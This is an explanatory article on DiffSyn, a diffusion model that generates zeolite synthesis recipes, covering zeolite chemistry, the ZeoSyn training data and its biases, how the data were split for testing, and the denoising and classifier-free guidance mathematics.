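# DiffSyn: the MIT model that proposes recipes for making materials

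## What is DiffSyn, and what problem is it meant to solve?

DiffSyn is a generative AI model that proposes recipes for making zeolites. Zeolites are a family of crystals full of molecule-sized pores, and industry uses them as catalysts, filters and water softeners. A chemist specifies the zeolite they want and an organic molecule, called the template, around which the crystal's pores will form. The model returns a batch of possible recipes, which chemists call synthesis routes. Each recipe gives the proportions of the ingredients and how hot and how long to heat the mixture.

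Winn (2026) announced DiffSyn for MIT in *How generative AI can help scientists synthesize complex materials* on 2 February 2026, the day the paper describing the model appeared in Nature Computational Science. The lead author is Elton Pan, a PhD candidate in materials science at MIT, and the senior author is Elsa Olivetti, a professor of engineering there. Ten of the twelve authors give MIT addresses. The other two are Thorben Prein of the Technical University of Munich, who was a visiting student in Pan's department, and Manuel Moliner of the Instituto de Tecnología Química in Valencia, a centre for zeolite chemistry.

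The work had been public for more than a year by then. Pan, Kwon and colleagues presented an earlier version, *A Chemically-Guided Generative Diffusion Model for Materials Synthesis Planning* (2024), as a spotlight paper at a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Its abstract includes comparisons with other models but no laboratory work. The journal received the full manuscript on 22 April 2025. A preprint, Pan, Kwon, Liu and colleagues' *DiffSyn* (2025), followed in September and already included a laboratory test, in which the team used the model's recipes to make one zeolite, UFI. The journal accepted the manuscript on 18 December.

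### Designing a material and making it

Large computer searches through chemical compositions and crystal structures have turned up millions of candidate materials that should be stable. Pan, Kwon and colleagues argue in the journal paper, *DiffSyn*, that the difficulty of working out how to make materials now holds the field back. In Winn's article, Pan compares the problem to that of a baker who knows which cake to make but not how to bake it. Working out how to make a single material can take weeks or months of experiments with temperatures, times and proportions.

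A small benchmark from the start-up Discovered Materials illustrates the gap. *Material Discovery Bench* tests how well language models can find new heat-conducting insulators for computer chips. The seven models on its leaderboard found between 1.3 and 4.0 new materials per run, judged by calculation alone. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found any with a plausible synthesis route, and it found just one. Newer models have come out since, and one benchmark on one class of material is limited evidence, but the results show the same imbalance that Pan and colleagues describe.

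The computation needed to simulate a material atom by atom grows steeply with the number of atoms. For complicated materials, according to Pan and colleagues, this rules out accurately modeling the physics that determines what forms and how fast, so their recipes can't be calculated this way. DiffSyn instead learns from more than 23,000 recipes that chemists have already tried and published.

DiffSyn covers only zeolites, which are a minority of the millions of computed candidates, but zeolites have a version of the same problem. Chemists classify them by framework, the pattern in which the atoms connect, and give each framework a three-letter code such as CHA or FAU. *ZeoSyn* (Pan, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the recipe collection, reports that chemists had made 264 frameworks, while thousands seem thermodynamically possible. The official list grows slowly. In April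 2025, the *Framework Type codes* of the IZA Structure Commission, the international body that assigns the codes, listed 260 frameworks, only 85 of them added since 2007. The commission approved another, HEI, on 27 January 2026, six days before the DiffSyn announcement.

### What a zeolite is

Most zeolites consist of silicon, aluminium and oxygen. Each silicon or aluminium atom sits at the centre of a tetrahedron with an oxygen atom at each of its four corners, and neighbouring tetrahedra share corners. Chemists call the central atoms T-atoms. The linked tetrahedra form rings, and the rings form cages and channels with pores of a very regular size. The zeolite frameworks LTA and FAU, for instance, contain the same kind of cage, but the cages connect differently. The openings into LTA are about 0.41 nanometres wide and those into FAU about 0.74, so a molecule that passes easily into FAU may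 not fit into LTA.

That regularity makes zeolites useful as molecular sieves, for drying gases or separating the components of air. Their chemistry is useful too, because each aluminium atom in the framework leaves a negative charge that a loosely held positive ion has to balance. When that ion is sodium, it can be exchanged for calcium in hard water, which softens the water and is why laundry detergent contains so much zeolite. With hydrogen ions instead, the zeolite becomes a solid acid that can break up large oil molecules. Mobil and Union Carbide began using a FAU zeolite for this in the 1960s, according to *Zeolite Properties, Methods of Synthesis, and Selected Applications*. The ratio of silicon to aluminium in the finished crystal matters in practice because it determines how many of these charged sites there are.

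### From gel to crystal

*Simple organic structure directing agents for synthesizing nanocrystalline zeolites* describes a fairly simple synthesis that shows what a recipe has to specify. The chemists began with a water solution of the template, or organic structure-directing agent (OSDA), which was a positively charged organic molecule supplied as its hydroxide. They mixed in a silicon source (a suspension of fine silica particles) and an aluminium source (aluminium hydroxide), and stirred until enough water had evaporated. This left the gel, the water-based mixture from which the zeolite crystallizes. For every unit of silica (SiO₂), the gel contained 0.017 to 0.033 units of alumina (Al₂O₃), 0.4 of template and 15 of water.

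The gel then sat at 150 °C for 14 days in a sealed steel vessel with a Teflon lining. Sealing the vessel keeps the water liquid well above its normal boiling point. *Sustainable zeolite synthesis*, a review by Li, Kamarudin and colleagues (2026), describes what happens inside. The solid ingredients dissolve, the dissolved silicate and aluminate units start to join, small crystal nuclei appear, and the nuclei grow. The template guides how the units join, so that cages and channels form around it. Its positive charge also balances the negative charge of the aluminium sites.

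After the two weeks, the chemists filtered off the solid, washed it and dried it at 100 °C. The crystals still had template molecules stuck in their pores, so the last step was to burn the template out by heating them in air at 580 °C for six hours. This step, called calcination, wastes the template, often the most expensive ingredient, and uses a good deal of energy.

DiffSyn reduces such a procedure to twelve numbers, ten for the gel and two for the heating. Four of the gel numbers are ratios between framework-building elements, and the other six are amounts of an ingredient per T-atom in the gel, written "/T". The last column of the table shows the synthesis above in this form, using the gel with the most aluminium. One unit of silica and 0.033 of alumina contain 1 silicon atom and 0.066 aluminium atoms, or 1.066 T-atoms, so 15 units of water come to about 14 per T-atom.

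| Number | What it describes | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Si/Al | silicon per aluminium, in the gel | about 15 |
| Al/P | aluminium per phosphorus | no phosphorus |
| Si/Ge | silicon per germanium | no germanium |
| Si/B | silicon per boron | no boron |
| Na⁺/T | sodium ions | none added |
| K⁺/T | potassium ions | none added |
| OH⁻/T | hydroxide ions | about 0.38, if each template molecule brings one |
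| F⁻/T | fluoride ions | none added |
| H₂O/T | water | about 14 |
| SDA/T | template | about 0.38 |
| Crystallization temperature | heating of the sealed gel | 150 °C |
| Crystallization time | heating of the sealed gel | 336 hours |

The empty rows matter for other zeolites. Phosphorus is essential to a large group of zeolite-like materials made from aluminium phosphate. Germanium makes the framework more flexible, which helps stabilize large pores. Boron can occupy sites in the framework that aluminium later takes over. Sodium and potassium ions guide the structure much as a template does, while hydroxide and fluoride help dissolve the silicon and aluminium sources. In a 2024 literature survey, Pan and colleagues found that Si/Al in the gel mostly falls between 5 and 40, and that the ions and the template mostly stay below one per T-atom. Carefully designed templates may need only about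 0.05 per T-atom, but chemists often add far more, partly to control how alkaline the gel is.

The twelve numbers in a DiffSyn recipe leave out which silica or aluminium compound to buy, and whether to add seed crystals, small crystals of the target that help to start crystallization. The chemist also has to choose the template, which is an input to the model. Pan and colleagues expect users to get a suitable one from other software, which picks templates by simulating how well they fit a framework.

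Even so, five settings for each of the twelve numbers would make about 244 million possible recipes, and the single synthesis described above took two weeks. Chemists rely on experience and vary one factor at a time, as Pan points out in Winn's article. This approach is limited because the factors interact. A hotter gel crystallizes sooner, for example, so chemists need to vary time and temperature together, since knowing the best time at 150 °C is little help in finding the best time at 180 °C.

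### One material, many recipes

Very different gels can produce the same framework. *Prediction of Adsorption and Diffusion Behaviors of CO2 and CH4* describes a pure-silica CHA zeolite made with fluoride and only 3 units of water per T-atom, at 150 °C for 24 hours. SAPO-34 also has the CHA framework, but *Molecular elucidating of an unusual growth mechanism for polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons* describes making it from a gel of aluminium, phosphorus and a little silicon, with about 11 units of water per T-atom and no fluoride, at 200 °C for 48 hours.

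Those two syntheses used different templates, so they would be separate queries to DiffSyn. But even with the same template, a framework can have more than one recipe. For the framework AEL with the template dipropylamine, the published recipes in the *DiffSyn* preprint fall into two main clusters, which statisticians call modes.

One recipe can also produce several solids at once. Muraoka, Sada and colleagues (2019) explain in *Linking synthesis and structure descriptors from a large collection of synthetic records* that this is hard to predict for zeolites because they are metastable, meaning that a more stable arrangement of the same atoms exists. Which solid forms depends on which pathway is fastest. Two solids that can grow from the same or similar gels are called competing phases. If both grow, the chemist gets a mixture. If the gel stays hot for too long, the desired crystal may turn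 into a denser one.

FAU and LTA compete in this way, and *Rational design, synthesis, characterization and catalytic properties* describes similar gels for the two. The FAU recipe works out to about 35 units of water and 1.6 sodium ions per T-atom, and the LTA recipe to about 35 and 1.7. Both gels spent a day at 50 °C and then went to 75 °C, for 48 hours to make FAU and 12 hours to make LTA. The main difference in composition is the Si/Al ratio, which is 4.5 for FAU and 1 for LTA. A recipe planner could get most of these numbers right and still lead a chemist to the wrong zeolite if it got this ratio wrong.

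### Why a single answer can fail

Earlier machine-learning models for synthesis mostly used regression, which predicts a single best value for each number in a material's recipe. Suppose five published recipes for a zeolite heat the gel at 100 °C for ten days, and five others heat it at 180 °C for one day. Suppose also that above 130 °C the crystal collapses into a dense, useless solid if it stays in the vessel for more than two days. A regression model could predict the average of the ten recipes, 140 °C for five and a half days, which would produce the useless solid.

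Even a well-trained model can make this mistake. If the penalty during training is the squared error, a model that predicts 140 °C is off by 40 degrees every time, for an average penalty of 1,600. A model that predicts 100 °C is exactly right half the time and off by 80 degrees the other half, for an average penalty of 3,200. So training pushes the model towards 140 °C, a temperature no one uses. With the absolute error, both predictions have an average penalty of 40, so training doesn't favour either one. The absolute error favours a real temperature only when one recipe is more common, say by six to four, and then the model returns the common recipe and omits the other.

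Pan and colleagues report something like that last, milder failure for AEL, where the two regression models they tried found one of the two clusters and missed the other. A chemist could still have made the material from such an answer, but would not have learned of a second way, which might have been cheaper or faster.

Pan and colleagues also object that regression treats the numbers in a recipe as independent. In the invented example, someone who knew the two good temperatures and the two good times, but not which went with which, could end up heating the gel at 180 °C for ten days. The useful answer is a set of complete recipes, in which each temperature is paired with its own time and gel.

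DiffSyn is designed to give that kind of answer. It is a diffusion model, a type of generative model best known for making images, and it produces all twelve numbers of a recipe together, starting from random noise. An ideal model of this kind, run repeatedly for the invented zeolite, would return the slow, cool recipe about half the time and the fast, hot one the other half, with small variations on each and very little in between. Those proportions would reflect how often chemists have published each kind of recipe, not which is better. If nine in ten published recipes were slow, about nine in ten suggestions would be slow too.

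## What did the model learn from?

DiffSyn's training data come from ZeoSyn, a collection of zeolite recipes that Pan and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 23,961 recipes from 3,096 journal articles dated 1966 to 2021. The recipes cover 921 templates and 233 frameworks, which were most of the frameworks chemists had made by then.

Earlier collections were smaller, and each left out something a recipe planner needs. Muraoka and colleagues' collection had 686 recipes for 23 frameworks but no templates. In *Discovering Relationships between OSDAs and Zeolites through Data Mining*, Jensen, Kwon and colleagues (2021) gathered 5,663 recipes with their templates, but recorded only which elements the gel contained, not how much of each, so a model couldn't learn proportions from them. Several of the same researchers later built ZeoSyn, which combines the amounts, the heating conditions, the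 template and the product.

### Collecting the recipes

Chemists usually describe a synthesis in a paragraph of the experimental section, or in a table of several runs. To find these descriptions, Pan and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of scientific papers, for the terms "zeolite", "aluminophosphate", "molecular sieve" and "OSDA". They found about 130,000 papers.

Software then went through the tables and synthesis sections. It used simple pattern matching, which can find a number followed by "°C", and a language-processing model for the harder job of picking out the names of chemicals and materials in running text. Software like this could easily mistake a drying temperature for the crystallization temperature, so the researchers checked each extracted recipe by hand three times against the article and its supporting information. They also converted every template's name into a standard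 text code for its structure, because chemists may write "TMAda" in one paper and "trimethyladamantyl ammonium" in another.

The 3,096 articles in ZeoSyn are about 2.4% of the papers the search found. Many of the others were probably about using zeolites, not making them. The team left out patents, which may be the only published source for some frameworks.

### What a record holds

The table shows how the two-week synthesis described earlier, with the most aluminium-rich gel, would look as a ZeoSyn record. It also shows what DiffSyn does with each field.

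| Field | Entry for the two-week synthesis | Role in DiffSyn |
|---|---|---|
| Gel composition | 1 silicon, 0.066 aluminium, 0.4 template, about 0.4 hydroxide, 15 water | the model proposes it, as ten numbers |
| Crystallization conditions | 150 °C, 336 hours | the model proposes them |
| Template | the organic molecule, as a text code | the user supplies it |
| Product | the three-letter code of the framework | the user supplies it |
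| Precursors | silica suspension, aluminium hydroxide, template hydroxide | none |
| Measurements of the product | Si/Al ratio in the crystal, crystal size, crystallinity or surface area, if the article gives them | none |
| Source | year and digital identifier of the article | none |

DiffSyn leaves out much of the detail in ZeoSyn. ZeoSyn's gels include 51 components, but DiffSyn's ten gel numbers cover only the most common ones. They omit titanium, which chemists add to make oxidation catalysts, and strontium, which can speed up the crystallization of CHA. Some syntheses use two or more templates, but a DiffSyn query takes only one.

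ZeoSyn also records the precursors, the compounds that supply the silicon, aluminium and other elements. DiffSyn leaves these out, along with seed crystals, because it works only with quantities that can vary continuously. Pan and colleagues acknowledge in *DiffSyn* that both can change which material forms and suggest that other types of generative model could handle them.

The only conditions on the list of what ZeoSyn records are the crystallization temperature and time. The list doesn't include how long the gel rested before heating or whether the vessel rotated in the oven. *ZSEE*, a separate dataset meant for automated laboratories, covers procedures in more detail. It labels the individual operations in written zeolite procedures, using 16 types of step and 13 types of detail about them.

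*The promise and pitfalls of AI for molecular and materials synthesis* (David, Sun and Coley, 2023) warns about such hidden variables, and about "unknown unknowns" that no one has thought to write down. Two chemists could follow recipes with the same twelve numbers and get different solids because one let the gel rest overnight. A model trained on the twelve numbers could only treat the difference as chance.

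### Runs that failed

About a quarter of the recipes in ZeoSyn did not produce a zeolite. Some gave an amorphous solid, in which the atoms have no regular pattern, and others gave a dense crystal without useful pores. Zeolite chemists often list such results next to the runs that worked, whereas researchers in many fields seldom publish them. ZeoSyn also records runs that gave two solids at once. TON often appears with MFI, for example, and FAU with GIS.

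In their 2024 paper, Pan and colleagues used the failures to help train a classifier that works in the opposite direction from DiffSyn. It takes a recipe and predicts the product, with "failed" as one of 220 possible answers. On recipes held back from training, it was right about 73% of the time.

It's less clear whether DiffSyn learned from the failed runs, and Pan and colleagues don't say that it did in either version of the paper. The model's design suggests it didn't, at least not in the ordinary way, because each training recipe normally comes with a description of the framework it produced. That description includes features such as ring sizes, which the team took from the IZA's database of zeolite structures. An amorphous solid has no framework to describe, and a dense crystal such as quartz isn't in the database.

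If the team did drop the failures, DiffSyn could still learn something about recipes that go wrong. A run that was meant to make FAU but made LTA would go into the data as an LTA recipe, so the model could learn which conditions produce one zeolite rather than the other. But the data would not show which conditions produce amorphous solids instead of zeolites, so DiffSyn could propose a recipe very close to a published failure without having been trained on any evidence that it might fail.

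### Putting the numbers on one scale

The twelve numbers in a recipe have very different ranges, and most have lopsided distributions. Crystallization, for example, often takes a few days but sometimes several weeks. Pan and colleagues therefore applied a quantile transformation, which replaces each value with its rank, scaled from 0 to 1.

Suppose there were only five recipes, with times of 24, 48, 72, 168 and 720 hours. The table compares the transformation with simple rescaling, which sets the shortest time to 0 and the longest to 1 and keeps the gaps between times in proportion.

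| Crystallization time | Simple rescaling | Quantile transformation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 48 hours | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 72 hours | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 168 hours | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| 720 hours | 1 | 1 |

With simple rescaling, one very long synthesis squeezes the other four into the bottom fifth of the scale, where the difference between one day and three almost disappears. The quantile transformation spaces all five times evenly. Reversing it turns the model's output into a usable recipe. For example, an output of 0.625 is halfway between 0.50 and 0.75, so it converts to 120 hours, halfway between 72 and 168.

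When many recipes share the same value, the transformation converts a whole range of model outputs back to that value. If the five times were 24, 168, 168, 168 and 720 hours, the three identical times would fill the range from 0.25 to 0.75, and any output in that range would convert back to exactly 168 hours. Something similar should happen on a smaller scale in the real data wherever chemists favour a round number, so the model can return that number exactly even if its raw output is slightly off.

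### Dividing the data for a fair test

To test whether the model could do more than repeat what it had learned, the team held out part of the data. They split the data by zeolite–template system, meaning one framework paired with one template, so all the recipes for a given system went into the same set. Of the 2,320 systems, 1,856 went into the training set and 464 into the test set.

This is stricter than dividing the recipes at random. Chemists tend to vary one factor at a time, so one article may contain eight nearly identical recipes for the same zeolite and template. If six of them went into training and two into testing, a model could score well on those two by memorizing the other six. Pan and colleagues tested their 2024 classifier on a random split, so memorization may account for some of its 73% accuracy.

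A test system can still share its framework or its template with systems in the training set. For example, CHA could appear in the training set with one template and in the test set with another, which could itself appear in the training set with AEI. The model would then have learned from recipes for CHA and from recipes that use the second template, but from none that combine them. This is probably common, because there are about ten systems for every framework. Pan and colleagues point out the overlap in the supplement to *DiffSyn*. They also scored the model on the test systems in which both the framework and the template were new, and it did slightly worse.

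The training and test data could still overlap in other ways. An article that tries one gel with five templates can produce up to five systems, and if these are divided between training and test, both sets may reflect the same laboratory's habits. The split also isn't by date, so DiffSyn may have trained on recipes from 2015 and been tested on a system from 1990, when later work had already filled in much of the surrounding chemistry. A chemist trying to make something for the first time doesn't have that later work to draw on. The test is therefore a reasonable check on whether DiffSyn can fill gaps in what chemists know, but a weaker one on whether it can predict what they'll find next.

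The team also set aside a random eighth of the training set to choose the model's settings, which left about 70% of the data for training. If the recipes were spread evenly over the systems, this would be about 17,000 recipes with the failed runs or 12,500 without them. The often-quoted figure of more than 23,000 is the size of the full ZeoSyn dataset, and the model that Pan and colleagues tested learned from fewer recipes.

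### Habits in published recipes

A published recipe reflects what a chemist chose to try and then chose to report. The crystallization times in the zeolite syntheses described so far are 12, 24, 48 and 336 hours, all multiples of 12, because they follow people's schedules rather than the crystals' growth. If a zeolite finishes growing after 130 hours and the chemist opens the vessel after a week, the published time will be 168 hours.

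DiffSyn and the models that Pan and colleagues compared it with all struggle to predict crystallization time, and the researchers suspect that this rounding is part of the reason. On the broader problem of human bias in reaction data, *DiffSyn* cites a 2019 Nature paper by Jia and colleagues, *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*. As its title indicates, such biases can also limit exploration. If chemists keep returning to the same conditions, a model trained on their results will tend to suggest those conditions too.

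DiffSyn seems to exaggerate somewhat chemists' tendency to report common values. The supplement to *DiffSyn* notes that the generated recipes can cluster around these values even more tightly than the published ones do. It gives temperature as an example, since chemists are more likely to report 150 °C than 153 °C.

The recipes are also spread unevenly across zeolites. MFI has the most in ZeoSyn, which Pan and colleagues attribute to its industrial importance. Zeolites with small, medium and large pores have between 5,250 and 5,769 recipes per group, while those with extra-large pores have only 716. Zeolites with extra-large pores are less stable and usually need bulky, expensive templates, so the model has the least data on the group where chemists may need the most help.

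The same goes for the ingredients. Some families of template are popular partly because they are easy to make from cheap starting materials. Jensen and colleagues found that chemists had used the most different templates to make the frameworks MFI, MTW, *BEA, CHA and MOR. These frameworks are also among the most widely used in industry, so they get more research. They may be easier to make with many different templates, or chemists may just have tried more templates.

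Most of the AEL recipes in the training data use aluminium and phosphorus. Pan and colleagues suggest that commercial interest may have skewed the literature towards them, because a version of AEL containing silicon, aluminium and phosphorus is useful for removing wax from fuels. When a chemist asks for AEL, DiffSyn should therefore mostly propose gels with phosphorus, but this is little evidence of how well the alternatives would work.

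The failed runs in ZeoSyn don't remove this problem, because they include only the failures that someone chose to publish. A chemist who gets an amorphous solid ten times before the first success may report one of those failures, or none. The true failure rate could be far higher than a quarter.

### Doubts about text-mined recipes

Wenhao Sun, a materials scientist at the University of Michigan, helped build large recipe collections for other inorganic materials. Sun and David (2024) report in *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights* that work from 2016 to 2019 extracted 31,782 recipes for solid-state synthesis, in which chemists typically heat mixed powders, and 35,675 for synthesis in solution. Sun later questioned what the collections were good for, although one would expect so many recipes to be valuable for training models that predict how to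 make new materials.

The benefit that Sun and David describe came from anomalous recipes, which led to new hypotheses about how materials form. The researchers later confirmed these hypotheses by experiment. They call for rethinking how to get the most value out of large historical datasets.

This is a problem for a model like DiffSyn, because unusual recipes have little influence on it. For example, two of the published recipes for AEL with dipropylamine combine a very low temperature with a very long time, and DiffSyn's suggestions miss both. Missing two outliers lowers its scores only slightly, but a chemist who wanted to understand how AEL forms might have started with them.

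Zeolites suit this approach better than most materials. ZeoSyn has about a third as many recipes as Sun's two collections combined, but they all cover one family of materials and one basic procedure, so the same twelve numbers can describe a large share of them. People checked the entries by hand. The published failures are also available, whether or not DiffSyn used them. There are about 75 successful recipes per framework on average, though very unevenly distributed, and a model needs repeated examples to learn a range of recipes rather than just one. Pan seems to accept that zeolites are unusual in this respect, since he told Winn that high-quality data are now the bottleneck for other classes of material.

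These advantages address concerns about the number of recipes and errors in extracting them, but they do much less about the influence of researchers' habits. Careful checking can confirm that an article says 150 °C, but if no one tried 130 °C, someone has to run that experiment to find out what would happen.

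## How does DiffSyn turn random noise into a recipe?

DiffSyn starts from twelve random numbers and adjusts them in a thousand small steps until they form a plausible recipe for the requested zeolite. Pan and colleagues added known amounts of random noise to published recipes and trained DiffSyn's neural network to predict the noise they had added.

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) used this method to generate images in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, and DiffSyn uses their equations almost unchanged. It mainly adds a description of the zeolite and the template, which steers the process towards the right material.

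### Adding noise

Training begins with a real recipe, x₀, whose twelve numbers the quantile transformation has already put on a scale from 0 to 1. One noising step shrinks each number slightly and adds a small random amount:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) × xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ × z

Here z is a fresh random draw for each number, from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value βₜ sets how much noise step t adds, and the list of these values is the noise schedule. Pan and colleagues don't give their schedule in the paper, so the examples below use the one from Ho and colleagues, in which β rises evenly from 0.0001 at step 1 to 0.02 at step 1,000.

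Take a recipe with just two numbers, a temperature that rescales to 0.40 and a time that rescales to 0.75. At the first step, √(1 − β) is 0.99995 and √β is 0.01. If the random draws are 1.2 and −0.5, the step gives:

- temperature: 0.99995 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 1.2 = 0.412
- time: 0.99995 × 0.75 + 0.01 × (−0.5) = 0.745

The recipe has hardly changed at this stage, but the shrinking compounds, and after a thousand steps it has almost erased the original values. Without the shrinking, the noise would accumulate on top of a recipe still at full strength.

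Running hundreds of steps to get each noisy example would be slow, and there is a shortcut. Write αₜ for 1 − βₜ. After two steps, the recipe has shrunk by a factor of √(α₁α₂). The noise from the first step has also shrunk, so the total variance of the noise is α₂(1 − α₁) + (1 − α₂), which simplifies to 1 − α₁α₂. Two normal draws add up to another normal draw, so a single draw can stand in for both. The same pattern holds for any number of steps. With ᾱₜ for the product of all the α values up to step t, the formula for jumping straight there is:

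xₜ = √ᾱₜ × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε

The symbol ε is again a normal draw for each number. The table shows the two multipliers under Ho and colleagues' schedule.

| Step | Multiplier on the recipe | Multiplier on the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

By the last step, the result is almost pure noise. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) gives the general condition for this, which is enough steps and a well-behaved noise schedule. DiffSyn depends on this because it starts generating from random noise. If the starting point had to contain traces of a recipe, DiffSyn would need the recipe before it could generate it.

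DiffSyn adds noise to all twelve numbers at once, so the network always works on a complete noisy recipe and can learn which values occur together.

### Predicting the noise

Each round of training takes a recipe at random, picks a step between 1 and 1,000, draws the noise ε and uses the shortcut to make xₜ. The network receives xₜ and the step number, and outputs its guess at ε. The penalty is the squared difference between the guess and the truth, added up over the twelve numbers:

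‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's guess. In the two-number example, the true noise was 1.2 and −0.5. A guess of 1.0 and −0.1 would incur a penalty of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, and training would then adjust the network slightly to reduce it.

Predicting the noise gives the same information as predicting the recipe, because anyone who knows xₜ and the noise can solve the shortcut formula for x₀. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that predicting the noise is also a rescaled version of predicting the slightly cleaner recipe one step back. The reasons for choosing noise are practical. The theory behind the method weights the error at each step differently, and Ho and colleagues got much better images by dropping those weights. Their FID, which measures how far a collection of generated images is from a collection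 of real ones, fell from 13.51 to 3.17. DiffSyn uses the unweighted version.

Squared error also pushed the regression model in the earlier example towards a useless average. DiffSyn avoids this because it produces a recipe in several steps. Suppose half the recipes for a zeolite have a rescaled temperature of 0.2 and half have 0.8, and that the current noisy value is 0.70. The estimate with the lowest squared error is still an average of 0.2 and 0.8, but each is weighted by how likely it is that adding that level of noise to it would give 0.70.

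| Step | Best estimate of the original value |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.80 |

At step 500, the noise is so strong that 0.70 could have come from either group, so the estimate is close to the useless average. But the model moves only a tiny distance towards it before estimating again. By step 20, so little noise is left that 0.70 almost certainly came from 0.8. Another run that had drifted towards low values would end at 0.2, so a batch of runs would contain both temperatures.

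### Taking the noise away

To generate a recipe, DiffSyn draws twelve numbers from the normal distribution and works backwards from step 1,000. At each step, it subtracts part of the predicted noise and undoes the shrinking, which gives the mean of the next value:

μ = (xₜ − βₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ) × predicted noise) / √αₜ

It then adds a little fresh noise with variance βₜ:

xₜ₋₁ = μ + √βₜ × z

The formula works on the two-number example. At step 1, βₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ) is 0.01. If the network predicts the noise perfectly, the mean for the temperature is (0.412 − 0.01 × 1.2) / 0.99995, which is 0.40, the original value. Ho and colleagues' procedure adds no fresh noise at the last step, so it would recover the recipe exactly.

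Earlier steps make smaller corrections. At step 250, the model subtracts only about 0.7% of the predicted noise, then adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.07. The fresh noise is usually larger than the correction, but it has no preferred direction, so over many steps it partly cancels out while the corrections keep pulling towards realistic recipes. The fresh noise is also necessary. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) notes that simply reducing this noise makes image models produce blurry pictures.

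The network learns only the mean, because the variance is fixed in advance at βₜ. Ho and colleagues got similar results with a slightly smaller fixed variance.

Pan and colleagues checked how the recipes changed as DiffSyn removed the noise. The generated recipes moved steadily closer to the published ones, and a growing share of them fell near a published recipe. The share of published recipes that had a generated one nearby stayed roughly constant. This makes sense if a thousand noisy recipes, scattered widely enough, already land near most published values of any one ingredient. Denoising would then mainly reduce the number of bad recipes.

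### Describing the zeolite and the template

Nothing so far depends on which zeolite the chemist wants. That information enters as an extra input to the network at every step.

DiffSyn describes the zeolite by its geometry. The IZA's database supplies the ring sizes and the size of the largest sphere that fits inside the framework. A program called Zeo++ calculates other measurements, such as the pore volume. All of these measurements stay the same however the crystal is rotated.

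A template molecule is more flexible, so software first generates several shapes it could take and relaxes each one using an approximate model of the forces between the molecule's atoms. The software then averages fourteen descriptors over these shapes. Five are the molecule's volume, weight, charge, accessible surface area and number of rotatable bonds. The other nine describe its shape and how its mass is distributed, including how far it departs from a sphere.

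These inputs limit what a chemist can ask for. If two templates have the same size, shape and charge, DiffSyn will treat them as the same molecule, even if one breaks down in a hot alkaline gel. The framework's geometry also doesn't specify which elements the framework contains, so a chemist can't ask for AEL without phosphorus and would have to pick the phosphorus-free recipes out of the results.

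An encoder, a small neural network, converts the zeolite's measurements into a list of learned numbers, and a second encoder does the same for the template. A third, the fusion encoder, combines the two lists into a single description, which Pan and colleagues call the chemical guidance. Combining them makes sense because a template's effect depends on the zeolite. A bulky template may suit one zeolite but be too large for the cages of another.

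Pan and colleagues plotted the encoders' outputs and found that zeolites with similar surface areas sit close together, as do templates with similar volumes or similar asphericity (how far a shape departs from a sphere). They take this as a sign that the representations are chemically meaningful. The plots do show that the encoders preserve some information from their inputs. But the template's volume and asphericity are two of the fourteen numbers fed to its encoder, so it would be surprising if the outputs didn't reflect them.

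The main text of *DiffSyn* also presents another way to describe the zeolite, an equivariant graph neural network. This treats every silicon and oxygen atom as a point linked to its neighbours and learns its own description of the structure. "Equivariant" means that when the crystal rotates, any directions in that description rotate with it. According to the supplement, the final model uses only the geometric measurements, though the main text could easily give the impression that it uses both. Recipes generated with the graph network had a Wasserstein distance of 0.60 from the published ones, compared with 0.53 for the measurements (lower is better). The graph network also took much longer to train and run.

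Pan and colleagues suggest that 233 frameworks are too few for a network to learn from scratch what a pore or a cage is, when the measurements already supply that information. This is plausible, but the graph network wasn't a very demanding baseline. It had a single layer, which passes information only between linked atoms, so it may have had trouble detecting pores many atoms across. Pan and colleagues also don't explain why neither score matches the 0.42 they report for the finished model. They may have made this comparison before they finished tuning.

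### Guidance

A network that receives the target can already generate recipes for it, but they may fit the target only loosely. Guidance exaggerates the target's influence. An older technique, classifier guidance, does this with a second network, trained to recognize which target a noisy example belongs to. DiffSyn uses the classifier-free version that Ho and Salimans introduced. In training, it blanks out the chemical guidance in a random 10% of cases, so that the same network also learns what zeolite recipes look like in general. When generating, it combines the two kinds of prediction. This is equation 7 of *DiffSyn*:

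s̃(xₜ, t, c) = (1 + w) × s(xₜ, t, c) − w × s(xₜ, t, ∅)

In this formula, c is the chemical guidance, ∅ is the blank and w is the guidance strength. The score, s, is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability, so it points in the direction in which a noisy recipe becomes more probable most quickly. It equals minus the predicted noise divided by √(1 − ᾱₜ), so the formula also works with the predicted noise in place of the score.

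The reason for subtracting the general prediction becomes clearer after rearranging:

s̃ = s(c) + w × [s(c) − s(∅)]

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a recipe x belongs to target c is p(c|x) = p(x|c) × p(c) / p(x). Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, and p(c) drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on the recipe. The gradient of log p(c|x) is therefore the gradient of log p(x|c) minus the gradient of log p(x), which is the bracket. So the bracket points towards recipes that are more recognizable as recipes for this target, as the separate classifier's gradient did. Adding w times the bracket amounts to sampling from a new distribution, proportional to p(x|c) × p(c|x)ʷ. Ho and Salimans caution that this holds only for perfect scores. The scores a real network estimates may not correspond to any classifier.

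Papers write the guidance strength in two ways that are easy to confuse. *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) starts from the general prediction and adds a multiple of the difference, and that multiple equals 1 + w. DiffSyn's w = 1 would be 2 on that scale, where 1 means no extra guidance.

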